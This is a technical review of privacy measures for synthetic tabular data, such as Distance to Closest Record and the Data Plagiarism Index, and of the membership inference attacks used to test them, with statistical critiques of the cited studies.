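1. The attacker trains 1,000 imitation generators on other records from the same population, adding the target's record to exactly half of the training sets.
2. For each imitation's output, the attacker counts how many synthetic records match the target on various random subsets of columns.
3. A classifier learns to tell from these counts whether the target was in the training set.
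4. The researchers test the classifier on new synthetic tables. Half come from generators trained on the real training set, and half from generators for which another record replaced the target.

Each person therefore has their own AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a table made with that person's record higher than one made without it. To limit computation, Yao and colleagues attacked only 100 records in each setup, which they chose using a score that identifies unusual records.

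In seven of the nine setups, every synthetic table passed both the DCR test and a stricter test that combined DCR, NNDR and IMS. The other two setups both used Baynet. On the UK census data, 12% of its tables failed the combined test and 1.1% failed DCR alone. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the combined test and none failed DCR.

Such high pass rates suggest that the closest synthetic records were usually farther from T than the closest fresh ones. They are not a sign that the generators were accurate, since a perfect generator would often fail by chance. Ties may also have raised the pass rates, because two equal percentiles count as a pass and distances are whole numbers when all columns are categorical, as in the UK census data.

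The attack still worked on many of the tables that passed. In most setups, a sizeable fraction of the 100 records had an AUC of at least 0.6, which Yao and colleagues treat as a sign of leakage, and some reached 0.8. For Baynet on the UK census data, the AUCs were as high on only the tables that had passed the combined test as on all tables, so removing the tables that failed did not remove the risk.

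These 100 records were unusual by design, so the researchers also attacked all 1,000 training records in the Adult–Baynet setup to see how far the risk extended. Every table passed again, but 200 of the 1,000 people had an AUC of at least 0.6, and 54 had at least 0.8. Chance can hardly explain this, because even with only 500 tables per person, the standard error of an AUC around 0.5 would be about 0.026, and fewer than one person in 1,000 should exceed 0.6 by luck. Since the other 800 people were below 0.6, a table-wide average could easily look safe while a minority was exposed.

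The small training set probably made the attack easier, since one person is 0.1% of a table of 1,000 records. In a hospital table of 100,000, an ordinary patient would usually have less influence on the output, though a patient with a unique value might still stand out.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a different percentile would have caught the leakage, but all the Adult–Baynet tables still passed at every threshold from 0 to the 10th percentile.

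Mean DCR did no better in the same setup. The AUCs of the 100 unusual records ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 and did not correlate with the mean DCR of the tables used to attack them. However, the training sets behind those tables differed by only a record or two in 1,000, so their true mean DCRs must have been almost identical. The result shows that mean DCR can't identify which people are exposed, but it leaves open whether mean DCR could rank different generators by risk.

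In the second part of the experiment, the researchers trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM diffusion models and drew one synthetic table from each. All 20 tables passed the DCR test. The researchers then ran the two attacks that had won the MIDST contest, using 200 members and 200 non-members per model. One attack used only generated data, while the other had full access to the trained model.

With the threshold set so that it accused none of the 200 non-members, the first attack found more than 5% of members for most tables and more than 10% for some. The attack with full access found more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models. (A threshold that clears 200 non-members doesn't guarantee zero errors: a new non-member would exceed it about once in 201 times.)

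A higher mean DCR is supposed to indicate more privacy, so it should correlate negatively with attack success if it is a useful measure. For TabDDPM the correlations were 0.47 for the first attack and 0.11 for the second; for ClavaDDPM they were 0.10 and −0.03. Yao and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relationship. But each correlation comes from only ten tables, so even the 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.85. The stronger finding is that all 20 tables passed even though attacks on them succeeded.

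### The record from "Holland-Netherlands"

The highest AUC in the first part, 0.94, was for a person in the Adult–CTGAN setup, the only one in the Adult data set whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN trained on this record, 92% of its synthetic tables contained that value, compared with none when it trained without the record. An attacker could therefore conclude that the target was in the training set whenever a synthetic table included someone from the Netherlands. This rule would find 92% of the cases with no false alarms, which gives an AUC of 0.96.

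The generator does not have to produce anyone similar to the target for this to work. Here is an invented illustration, with distance measured as the number of columns that differ:

| | Age band | Employer | Education | Marital status | Country | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30–39 | Private | Degree | Married | Holland-Netherlands | – |
| Synthetic record A | 30–39 | Private | Degree | Married | United States | 1 |
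| Synthetic record B | 60–69 | Government | School | Widowed | Holland-Netherlands | 4 |

A distance measure would flag Record A as a near-copy, but a generator could easily produce it without having seen the target. Record B resembles the target in only one respect, but that resemblance reveals that the target was in the training data. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in the real tables, where the synthetic records with the Dutch value were not the closest to the target. An attack that scored people by their distance to the nearest synthetic record would also have missed the leak.

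A generator of this kind takes its list of possible countries from the training table, so it cannot output a country that isn't in that table. CTGAN also trains its networks on rare values more often than they occur in the data, which may explain why a single record affected so many tables.

However, there were no false alarms only because the researchers drew every training set from the Adult data, in which nobody else was born in the Netherlands. The US population includes many people born there, and any of them could be in a real training set. An insurer with a Dutch applicant would therefore learn much less, unless it knew that the hospital had only one Dutch patient.

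Yao and colleagues argue that checking separately for unique values would fix only one of many possible leaks, since a rare combination of ordinary values could identify someone just as well. Their attack needed no advance information about countries, because it learned from the imitation generators which patterns change when the target is present. They recommend that publishers replace distance measures with membership attacks, especially if they want to claim that a table is legally anonymous.

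### The case for keeping distance measures

According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, DCR is meant to stop someone from passing off slightly altered training data as synthetic. It also serves as a check for overfitting. It was not designed to find a leak like this one. To run it, an auditor needs only the three tables and some minutes of computing, whereas the attack on classical generators required 1,000 imitation models for each person tested.

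Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, tested DCR and other privacy measures by creating risks of known size and checking whether each measure responded. Their version of DCR counts the synthetic records that lie closer to T than the closest 2% of real records do. They rescaled the count so that 0 means no more synthetic records than expected are this close, and 1 means all of them are.

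The researchers first planted copies by adding between 0% and 100% of the training records to a table of fresh real ones. DCR rose from about 0 to 1, roughly in line with the share leaked. Then they overtrained RealTabFormer, a generator based on the language model GPT-2, until its error on unseen data was twice its minimum. DCR rose from almost zero to 0.53 on Adult, 0.48 on a set of Texas hospital records and 0.57 on US census records from 1940. On the Texas data the identical match share reached only 0.016, so DCR detected near-copies that a count of duplicates would have missed. Removing up to 10% of the records as outliers made several of the attacks much less effective, but DCR remained higher for overtrained generators.

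Across these tests, DCR correlated strongly with the success of simulated attacks. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between measures based on robustness and speed, which would favour DCR. DCR took 7 to 135 seconds per data set, while some attacks took more than an hour. However, one membership attack and one attack that guessed hidden attributes were faster than DCR.

The finding is limited because Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested only no-box attacks. Several of these attacks search for synthetic records that resemble a target, so a correlation with DCR is partly built in. Five of the nine authors also have an interest in the result because they work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data and is listed in the 2023 survey as a user of NNDR.

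The two studies are compatible. Large-scale copying will usually raise DCR, but some people may still be identifiable when DCR is low. The disagreement is over which attackers matter. The 2025 experiment assumes an attacker who has plenty of similar records and the computing resources to train many models. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues consider such attacks unrealistic in most cases. They cite the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, under which whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is "reasonably likely" to use.

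That argument is somewhat convincing for an ordinary insurer, but less so for a table that stays public for decades while computing gets cheaper. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority says distance measures alone don't cover every privacy concern and describes membership attacks as a valuable way to find what they miss. This seems right, since DCR can give a good reason to stop a release but little reason to approve one.

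Publishing the scores can leak information, because an outsider who can submit altered tables for scoring could add a target's record and see whether the identical match share goes up. A company can also leak information by deleting synthetic records that are too close to real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed in 2023 that this filter leaves holes in the data. With two columns and 100,000 synthetic tables, they could locate every outlier in T from the holes around it. The method does not scale to many columns unless the attacker is targeting a particular record.

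### Avatars that lie between patients

*Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, August 2026) shows the same weakness in Avatar, a commercial method from Octopize that hospitals use. Avatar creates one synthetic record, or avatar, from each real one by taking a randomly weighted average of the k most similar patients. Researchers have used it with k = 2 to publish data on patients with multiple sclerosis. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues attacked Avatar and two similar methods.

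Avatar's designers assessed it with DCR, NNDR and two distance measures of their own, hidden rate and local cloaking. The hidden rate is the share of patients whose closest avatar is not the one made from their record. Local cloaking is the number of avatars closer to a patient than the patient's own avatar is. Lautraite and colleagues measured a hidden rate of 97.8% and a median local cloaking of 69 on a breast cancer data set of 449 patients, with k = 2. They concluded that such scores suggest no significant risk.

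Yet from those avatars alone, the attack reconstructed 122 of the 449 real records, and 80% of its proposed reconstructions were correct. With k = 2, each avatar lies on a straight line between two real patients. If several avatars reveal two such lines, the point where the lines cross is likely to be a patient that both pairs share. An avatar in the middle of its line can therefore be far from both patients and still help to locate them. On the other two data sets, which covered HIV patients and Californian housing, only 4.5% and 6% of the reconstructions were correct after the same filtering.

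Comparing the scores for the breast cancer data with chance would have made them look less reassuring. If avatars had no connection to particular patients, a patient's own avatar would have a 1 in 449 chance of being the closest, so about one patient would not be hidden. The observed rate of 97.8% means that ten patients were not hidden. Median local cloaking would be about 224 by chance, but the researchers observed 69.

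Even with a baseline, distance can understate the risk. In another test, this time with k = 10, Lautraite and colleagues tried to match each avatar to the patient it came from. For the HIV data, choosing the closest real record was correct for 4% of avatars. They then ran Avatar 200 times to learn where each patient's avatars tend to fall, and chose the patient whose pattern best fit each avatar, which was correct for 29%. The test assumes the attacker already has all the real records, so it is a benchmark and not a realistic threat.

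Their membership attack needs less information. The attacker sees only the published table, but knows the method and the value of k and can therefore train imitations of the generator. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attack on Avatar with k = 10 found roughly half of the members or more, compared with the 10% that guessing would find.

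## The Data Plagiarism Index: definition and statistical behaviour

The Data Plagiarism Index (DPI) replaces the distance to the nearest record with a count of the records nearby. Ward and colleagues proposed it in 2024, arguing that copying is a matter of proportion. A distance of zero reveals an identical match, but a distance above zero does not show how much of a person's information the synthetic table exposes. They also wanted a measure that works on wide tables with both numbers and categories and can serve as a membership inference attack.

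### Counting neighbours

The index gives each record x its own score, in four steps:

1. Pool the synthetic set S and the reference set R.
2. Find the k records in the pool that are nearest to x. These form its neighbourhood, D(x).
3. Count the synthetic records, s, and the reference records, r, in the neighbourhood, so that s + r = k.
4. Divide: ρ(x) = s / r.

The calculation does not use the training set T, except that x may come from it. An attacker with S and R can therefore score any record they hold.

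Ward and colleagues illustrate the index with three neighbourhoods of ten records:

| Synthetic | Reference | ρ | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Serious data-copying |
| 2 | 8 | 1/4 | Little copying, but possible underfitting around x |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Neither copying nor underfitting |

Ward, Wang and Cheng generally take 0 as a sign of underfitting, 1 as balance, and increasing values above 1 as increasingly significant plagiarism. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeat this scale in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, where they apply the index to counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a person's record that show what would have changed a model's decision. Ward, Wang and Cheng later used more cautious wording in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025), where a higher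 value means only that the area around x resembles the synthetic data more strongly.

### What chance alone produces

The 2024 paper does not say how often a perfect generator would produce each ratio, but this is easy to work out. If the generator is perfect and S and R are the same size, both are independent samples from one population. Each of the k neighbours is then equally likely to be synthetic or real, so s is close to a binomial count with k trials and a probability of 1/2. (It is not exactly binomial because the pool is finite, but the difference is negligible when k is a small part of it.) For k = 10,

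Pr[s ≥ 8] = (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

So about one record in 18, or about 550 people in a training set of 10,000, reaches the ratio in the "serious" example even though the generator has copied nobody. With k = 20, a ratio of 4 requires 16 synthetic neighbours, which happens by chance only 0.6% of the time. The same ratio is therefore much stronger evidence of copying when k is larger, and a ratio reported without k is hard to interpret.

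Values only slightly above 1 are weak evidence of copying, because even a perfect generator produces them for 38% of records with k = 10 and 41% with k = 20.

Averaging the ratios over a table does not solve the problem, because a ratio can be far above 1 but cannot fall below 0. For a perfect generator with k = 10, the finite ratios average about 1.29.

### Unequal sets and infinite ratios

When S and R differ in size, a perfect generator's typical ratio is about |S|/|R|, since each neighbour is synthetic with probability |S|/(|S| + |R|). This is a practical concern. In their *Synth-MIA* benchmark, Ward and colleagues train on 80% of each data set, generate as many synthetic records as there are training records, and divide the other 20% equally between the holdout set H and the reference set R. That makes S eight times as large as R. The table shows what a perfect generator would score:

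| Size of S relative to R | k | Chance that ρ is 4 or more | Chance that ρ is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Equal | 20 | 0.6% | 0.0001% |
| Twice | 10 | 30% | 1.7% |
| Twice | 20 | 15% | 0.03% |
| Eight times | 10 | 91% | 31% |
| Eight times | 20 | 94% | 9.5% |

For sets of these sizes, the original scale would indicate serious copying around almost every record, even with a perfect generator. Multiplying every ratio by |R|/|S| brings the typical value back to about 1. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same.

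The ratio is infinite when none of the k neighbours comes from R. With k = 1, it can only be zero or infinite. A program that discarded infinite values as errors would exclude the people whose records have only synthetic neighbours.

The synthetic share of the neighbourhood, s/k, is a safer form of the index. It equals ρ/(1 + ρ), which increases with ρ, so it ranks people in the same order. It also stays between 0 and 1, and the three examples become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Its chance level is p = |S|/(|S| + |R|), and its standard deviation for a perfect generator is about √(p(1 − p)/k). When the two sets are the same size, this is 0.16 for k = 10 and 0.11 for k = 20.

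However, the share does not distinguish between people who tie for the highest score. With k = 10 and S eight times as large as R, 31% of non-members would have only synthetic neighbours and therefore the highest score. An attacker who accused everyone with that score would wrongly accuse all of these non-members. A larger k or a larger reference set reduces these ties.

### An estimate of the density ratio

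The index also has a simple interpretation in terms of density. Let p_S(x) be the density of the generator's output at x and p(x) the density of the real population. Draw a ball around x just large enough to hold k records from the pool, and call its volume V. If neither density changes much inside the ball, then

s ≈ |S| · p_S(x) · V and r ≈ |R| · p(x) · V.

Dividing one by the other removes V:

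(|R|/|S|) · ρ(x) ≈ p_S(x) / p(x).

The index, corrected for the sizes of the sets, therefore estimates the density ratio, which is how much more concentrated the synthetic data is at x than real data is. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) also describes it in these terms. Unlike DOMIAS, an earlier attack based on the same ratio, the method does not require estimating either density separately.

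Statisticians had already studied almost the same estimator. In *Direct Estimation of Information Divergence Using Nearest Neighbor Ratios*, Noshad, Moon and colleagues (2017) pooled two samples, counted how many of a point's k nearest neighbours came from each, and took the ratio. They corrected for sample size and added 1 to the denominator, which gives s/(r + 1) in the notation used here. This version is always finite and ranks people in the same order as the index. It also removes nearly all of the upward bias. For a perfect generator and sets of equal size, its mean under the binomial model is 1 − 2^(−k), or 0.999 for k = 10.

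One person's score is still a noisy estimate. Suppose S and R are the same size and the generator places records around a patient at twice the proper density. Each neighbour is synthetic with probability 2/3, the same as in the rows of the table where S is twice the size of R. With k = 20, this patient's ratio would reach 4 only 15% of the time.

Noshad and colleagues estimated the overall difference between two distributions by averaging over many points, so the variance of their estimate shrinks as the samples grow. DPI scores each person separately, using only k neighbours. Extra data makes the neighbourhood smaller but does not reduce the chance variation in s unless k grows too.

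They also bound the bias of their estimate by terms of the order of

(k/N)^(γ/d) + 1/k,

where N is the sample size, d is the number of dimensions, and γ, which is at most 1, describes how smooth the densities are. The first term grows with k because a wider neighbourhood takes in places where the densities differ from those at x. With many columns, this happens even when k is small. If 30,000 pooled records filled a cube evenly, a smaller cube holding 20 of them would span 2.6% of each column's range in two dimensions but 48% in ten. The columns of a real table depend on each other, so the problem is usually less severe than this, but the "local" neighbourhood of a record in a wide table may not be very local.

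*A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) reports similar noise in a related estimator, which compares the distance from a record to its k-th neighbour in each set. In simulations with a single column and k = 15, the estimator performed well on average, but its results in the centre of the distribution varied much more than those of a method that fits the density ratio directly.

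### Testing the index on two simple generators

Over-representation also raises the density ratio around a training record, so a high ratio does not show that the generator copied the record. Meehan and colleagues use two examples to distinguish copying from over-representation, and these examples also make a good test of DPI.

In the first example, the generator models one of two equal clusters perfectly and ignores the other. Its output is twice as dense as it should be in the modelled cluster, so with sets of equal size the ratio is about 2 there and 0 in the other cluster. On the original scale, these values look like plagiarism in the modelled cluster and underfitting in the other, although the generator has copied no records. Holdout records score as highly as training records from the same cluster, so the AUC is 0.5 and the high ratio is not evidence of copying.

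In the second example, the generator outputs training records unchanged. In the simplest case, it outputs the whole training set once, and R is the same size. Each member then has an exact copy at distance zero. Its other k − 1 neighbours are a random mixture of other training records and reference records, because T and R come from the same population. With k = 20, a member has on average 10.5 synthetic neighbours and a non-member has 10. A member's ratio of synthetic to reference neighbours is therefore near 10.5/9.5 ≈ 1.1, which would count as good balance on the original scale.

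Comparing members with non-members helps only a little here. Under the binomial model, the AUC is 1/2 + C(2k, k)/2^(2k+1), where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k:

| k | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC when the generator publishes T unchanged | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

If no two people shared a row, an attack that used the distance to the nearest synthetic record would have an AUC of 1, because every member would be at distance zero.

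The index performs poorly on this generator because it ignores how close each neighbour is, so an exact copy counts the same as the twentieth-nearest record. To reach a typical ratio of 4 with k = 20, the generator would have to place about twelve copies or near-copies around the person, with the other eight neighbours divided equally between S and R. DPI therefore detects copying well when a generator produces many variations on the same training record, but poorly when it copies each record once.

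Ward and colleagues concede that distance is the right tool for finding identical matches, and that DPI can show that a table is not private but cannot show that it is. Readers might still expect a measure with "plagiarism" in its name to detect a training set published verbatim, so an auditor should check for exact and near-exact matches separately.

The opposite error is to mistake over-representation for copying. The index alone cannot distinguish the two, so members' scores need to be compared with those of non-members. Ward and colleagues make this comparison when they use DPI as an attack, but it applies to members as a group. If one patient has a ratio of 4 in a region that the generator over-represents, her score is weak evidence that her record was copied, even when members score higher on average. Comparing her with holdout patients from the same region would be more informative.

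### The formal definition does not work as printed

Ward and colleagues also give a formal definition of data-copying, which they adapt from Meehan and colleagues. The 2020 definition requires a synthetic record to be farther from the training set than a fresh one less than half the time. Ward and colleagues replace each distance with an indicator, which is 1 if a record lies in D(x) and 0 if it does not. Let B be the indicator for a random synthetic record and A the indicator for a random reference record. By their definition, a generator copies x if some neighbourhood D(x) satisfies

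Pr[B > A] < 1/2.

The inequality is the reverse of the intended one, because it treats larger values as farther away, as with distances, whereas a larger indicator means that a record is nearer. B is greater than A only when the synthetic record is inside the neighbourhood and the reference record is outside. If a is the share of the generator's output inside and b is the share of the population inside, the probability that B > A is a(1 − b). If the neighbourhood holds 1% of the population, a perfect generator gives 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01, which is below 1/2 and so counts as copying. A generator that puts 60% of its output there gives 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59, which does not count as copying.

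Another problem is that the printed definition restricts both distributions to D(x) before comparing them. Every record then lies inside D(x), so both indicators are always 1 and B is never greater than A. Read literally, the definition counts every generator as copying every record. Ward and colleagues kept this wording in the version for a 2024 workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference.

Reversing the inequality is not enough, because both records usually fall outside a small neighbourhood and the indicators tie. One fix is to ignore the ties and require that, when exactly one record is inside, it is the synthetic one more than half the time. If a and b are the probabilities that the synthetic record and the population record fall inside, this condition is a(1 − b) > b(1 − a), which simplifies to a > b. This means the generator puts a larger share of its output near x than the population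 has there, which is what the index measures.

The repaired definition is closer to over-representation than to the 2020 definition of copying. It also resembles the 2023 definition by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but does not require the excess to be large. None of these conditions on mass depends on whether the excess is there because the generator trained on x. A definition that did would have to compare a with its value when the same generator trains without x. The error in the definition does not affect the formula for ρ or the experiments, because neither uses it.

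### Choosing k, the distance and the encoding

Ward and colleagues use k = 20 and Euclidean distance in their main results, the settings that gave the best attack performance. They tested k = 5, 10, 20 and 30 on output from the diffusion model TabDDPM, trying each value with Euclidean distance and with the sum of absolute differences. They describe the results as fairly stable, with more variation for small data sets.

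No value of k suits every purpose. A small k is better for finding one or two very close copies, but it allows only a few possible scores and makes them noisy. Increasing k gives steadier scores, measured over a wider area. The analysis by Noshad and colleagues suggests that k should grow in proportion to N^(γ/(d+γ)), where d is the number of dimensions. With N = 15,000 and γ = 1, this gives about 122 in one dimension, 25 in two and 2 in ten. These figures are rough guides, because the formula leaves out an unknown constant and is meant for averages over many points.

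An auditor should choose k before looking at the scores, or correct for having tried several values. Even with a perfect generator and sets of equal size, 82% of records have a ratio above 1 for at least one k between 1 and 20.

The choice of distance matters just as much in tables that mix numbers and categories. One-hot encoding, a common approach, replaces a column of m categories with m columns, and each record has a 1 in the column for its category and 0 in the others. This expands the Adult census data to 109 columns. Two people in different categories differ in two of the new columns, which adds 2 to their squared Euclidean distance, while a numerical column scaled from 0 to 1 can add at most 1. The difference between married and single would therefore add more to the squared distance than the age difference between the youngest and oldest people in the data.

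In a paper on the evaluation library SynthEval, Lautrup (2024) recommends special distance functions for mixed data. The Python library synthyverse uses one of them, Gower distance, to compute Distance to Closest Record. It scales numerical columns to the range 0 to 1, halves the one-hot values and adds up the absolute differences. A mismatch between two categories then adds 1 to the distance, the same as the full range of a numerical column. Gower distance would also work for DPI.

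A better distance would still not help with a leak like the one from the "Holland-Netherlands" record. DPI counts only the k closest records, so it would probably miss the revealing ones too.

Ties in distance can also distort the ratio when a table has only a few categorical columns. Suppose S and R each hold 10,000 patients and the columns allow only 72 different rows. Each possible row then appears about 139 times on average in each set, so a typical patient has far more than 20 records at distance zero. The program's choice of 20 depends on how it breaks ties. If it takes them in the order of the pooled file and S comes first, all 20 are synthetic and the ratio is infinite regardless of what the generator did. Counting every record tied with the k-th neighbour or breaking ties at random avoids this.

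### Software

Computing the index needs only a nearest-neighbour search, for which fast algorithms exist. Ward and colleagues include it in *Synth-MIA*, their open-source Python library, where it averaged 0.12 seconds per run in their benchmark. They used Euclidean distance with k = 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. They set the scaling and one-hot categories from the synthetic data so that the attacker gains no information from the training table. As a result, a category missing from the synthetic table has no column of its own, which can bring a person with that rare value closer to everyone else.

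According to synthyverse's *DPI* documentation, the library uses k = 20 by default and takes half of the test set as R and the other half as non-members. An option, off by default, reduces the synthetic and member sets to the sizes of these two halves. Without it, S is again eight times as large as R if the split is 80:20 and there are as many synthetic records as training records. The function returns the AUC and scores for "lift", which usually means how much more common members are among the highest-scoring records than overall. These results depend on the ranking, so the unequal sizes do not inflate them directly, although they create more ties. Interpreting the ratio for a particular person also requires s, r and the sizes of both sets.

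## The Data Plagiarism Index as a membership inference attack

A high DPI score helps an attacker identify a patient as a member of the training data only if similar non-members score lower. Ward and colleagues accept that the index alone does not measure privacy risk, so they turned it into a membership inference attack, which tests whether members score higher than non-members.

### From a score to an attack

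The attack has three steps:

1. Split a real data set at random into three equal parts, T, H and R. Train the generator on T and produce a synthetic set S of the same size.
2. For every record x in T and H, compute ρ(x), the ratio of synthetic to reference records among its k nearest neighbours.
3. Answer "member" if ρ(x) is above a threshold c.

Ward and colleagues set c to the median score of all the tested records. This would be a poor rule for an insurer, because an attack only slightly better than guessing would label nearly half of the non-members as members. The choice does not affect their main results, which they report as AUCs.

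The attack specifies what the attacker knows, here S and R, and compares members with people who were never in the training data. Similarity measures usually do neither. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* gives these two omissions as the reason why Distance to Closest Record and counts of identical rows do not measure privacy risk. Over-representation raises the scores of members and non-members alike, so it does not raise the AUC.

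Ward and colleagues also propose using the attack to check claims of differential privacy. An auditor would take two training sets that differ in one record, generate synthetic tables from each, and use DPI scores to guess which set a table came from. Their formula for the resulting lower bound on ε is

ε ≥ ln max{α/(1 − β), β/(1 − α)},

where they define α as the true positive rate and β as the false negative rate. But those two rates always add up to 1, so both fractions equal 1 and the bound is always zero. The formula works if β is the true negative rate. A rule with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1% would then show that ε is at least ln 60, or about 4.1.

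### GAN-Leaks: distance as an attack score

The closest rival to DPI in the experiment is an attack from *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019), designed for generators of face photographs, hospital records and location histories. The attack assumes that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it. One can estimate that likelihood by drawing many outputs and summing e^(−distance to the record) over them. The nearest output usually dominates the sum, so the attack uses only that one and gives a record x the score −d_S(x), where d_S(x) is the distance from x to its nearest synthetic record.

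For tabular data, researchers often call this attack DCR, which is also the name of the privacy measure that companies use. The company test usually measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, while the attack measures the distance from a person's record to the nearest synthetic record. If a generator output only one patient's record, thousands of times, every distance in the company test would be zero, but the attack would expose only that patient.

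The uncalibrated score is less reliable because some records are easy to imitate whether or not the generator trained on them. A plain face against a plain background, for example, will have a close match in almost any set of generated faces. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a second generator on separate data. They subtract the record's distance to the second generator's best match from its distance to the first one's, and infer membership when the result is small. This calibration raised the AUC in every setting they tested, by 0.2 for one model.

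Ward and colleagues replace the second generator with the reference set. If d_R(x) is the distance from x to its nearest reference record, and higher scores indicate membership, the calibrated score is

g(x) = d_R(x) − d_S(x).

Later descriptions of the score in *Synth-MIA* by Ward and colleagues, *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, and Ward's dissertation flip the sign of d_R(x), giving −d_S(x) − d_R(x). This defeats the purpose of calibration. For example, an unusual patient might be 0.1 from the nearest synthetic record and 5 from the nearest reference record, while a typical patient is 0.1 from both. The original score is 4.9 for the unusual patient and 0 for the typical one, so the unusual patient is more likely to be a member. With two minus signs, the scores are −5.1 and −0.2, which reverses the order.

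The original sign is also consistent with *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes calibrated GAN-Leaks as a ratio of two densities, each a sum of extremely narrow Gaussians centred on the records. The logarithm of that ratio is proportional to d_R(x)² − d_S(x)², so a larger reference distance must count in favour of membership.

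The sign mistake may exist only in print and not in the code. The calibrated attack ranked slightly ahead of the uncalibrated one on average in *Synth-MIA* but well behind it in the ensembling study. These rankings don't show which sign the code used, so anyone using an implementation should check it.

### Where distances and counts disagree

GAN-Leaks and DPI both compare the synthetic and reference records near a person's record, but GAN-Leaks uses only the nearest record of each kind. The invented example below lists the ten nearest neighbours of each of two patients, marked S for synthetic or R for reference, with the distance to each neighbour.

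| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | S 0.1 | R 1.0 | R 1.1 | R 1.2 | S 1.3 | R 1.4 | R 1.5 | S 1.6 | R 1.7 | R 1.8 |
| Patient B | R 0.9 | S 1.0 | S 1.1 | S 1.2 | S 1.3 | R 1.4 | S 1.5 | S 1.6 | S 1.7 | S 1.8 |

Patient A has one synthetic near-copy in an area where synthetic records are otherwise scarce. Her calibrated GAN-Leaks score is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, but only three of her ten neighbours are synthetic, so her DPI is 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Patient B has no near-copy, and his GAN-Leaks score is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, but eight of his ten neighbours are synthetic, so his DPI is 8/2 = 4. An attacker using GAN-Leaks would therefore judge A more likely to be in the training data, while one using DPI would choose B.

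### The experiment on the Adult census data

Ward and colleagues ran the attacks on eight generators trained on the Adult data, with k = 20, Euclidean distance and five repetitions. Besides a Bayesian network, the diffusion model TabDDPM and CTGAN, they tested:

- an adversarial random forest, which builds its model of the data from decision trees;
- TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables;
- AdsGAN, a GAN with a penalty for output that is too close to real records;
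- PATEGAN, a GAN with differential privacy;
- a normalising flow, which turns random noise into data through a series of reversible steps.

The table gives the mean AUC of each attack and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Generator | DPI | Calibrated GAN-Leaks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.532 | 0.623 | 0.27 |
| Adversarial random forest | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.34 |
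| TabDDPM | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.40 |
| TVAE | 0.505 | 0.502 | 0.47 |
| CTGAN | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.44 |
| AdsGAN | 0.503 | 0.501 | 0.47 |
| PATEGAN | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.52 |
| Normalising flow | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.48 |

Some of these differences from 0.5 could be due to chance. The AUC is a Mann–Whitney count divided by the number of pairs, so for a generator that leaks nothing, its standard deviation with m members and n non-members is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). If m and n are each a third of the full Adult data set's 48,842 records, or about 16,300, the standard deviation is 0.003. An AUC above roughly 0.506 is hard to attribute to chance in a single run, and only the Bayesian network, the random forest and TabDDPM exceed it.

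Averaging five independent random splits would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.0014. Judged against that smaller figure, TVAE and CTGAN also show some leakage under DPI. But Ward and colleagues reported the values of k and the distance that worked best, which slightly favours DPI. Also, three of the sixteen reported standard deviations are 0.000, and five independent runs would agree that closely only about once in a thousand times. Either some of these figures are wrong or the runs were less independent than described, so it is safer to judge the results against 0.003.

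GAN-Leaks was a much better attack than DPI on the Bayesian network. A likely reason is that this generator samples from combinations of values it counted in the training table, so it can reproduce individual rows, and DPI is poor at detecting isolated copies.

Ward and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that DPI detects a different kind of copying. The table only weakly supports this. The correlation is highest for PATEGAN, where neither attack detected anything, and lowest for the Bayesian network, where both worked best. Much of the agreement must therefore come from chance patterns in S and R that affect both scores, and noise could explain much of the disagreement.

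A better test is whether the two attacks together identify more members than either does alone. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* offers some evidence that they do, because combinations of attacks ranked better on average than single attacks. Distance scores contributed more to those combinations than DPI did, even though DPI was the best single attack. In the same study, many pairs of attacks classified about 20–40% of records differently, but this is less informative, since two unrelated attacks that each labelled half of the records as members would differ on about 50%.

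### Strong words and small effects

Ward and colleagues write that TabDDPM "drastically" and "egregiously" copies some of its training data. Yet DPI's AUC against TabDDPM is 0.510, which means that a random member outscores a random non-member 51% of the time. If the leak were spread evenly over members and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, DPI would find about 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and only about 1.3% even for the Bayesian network.

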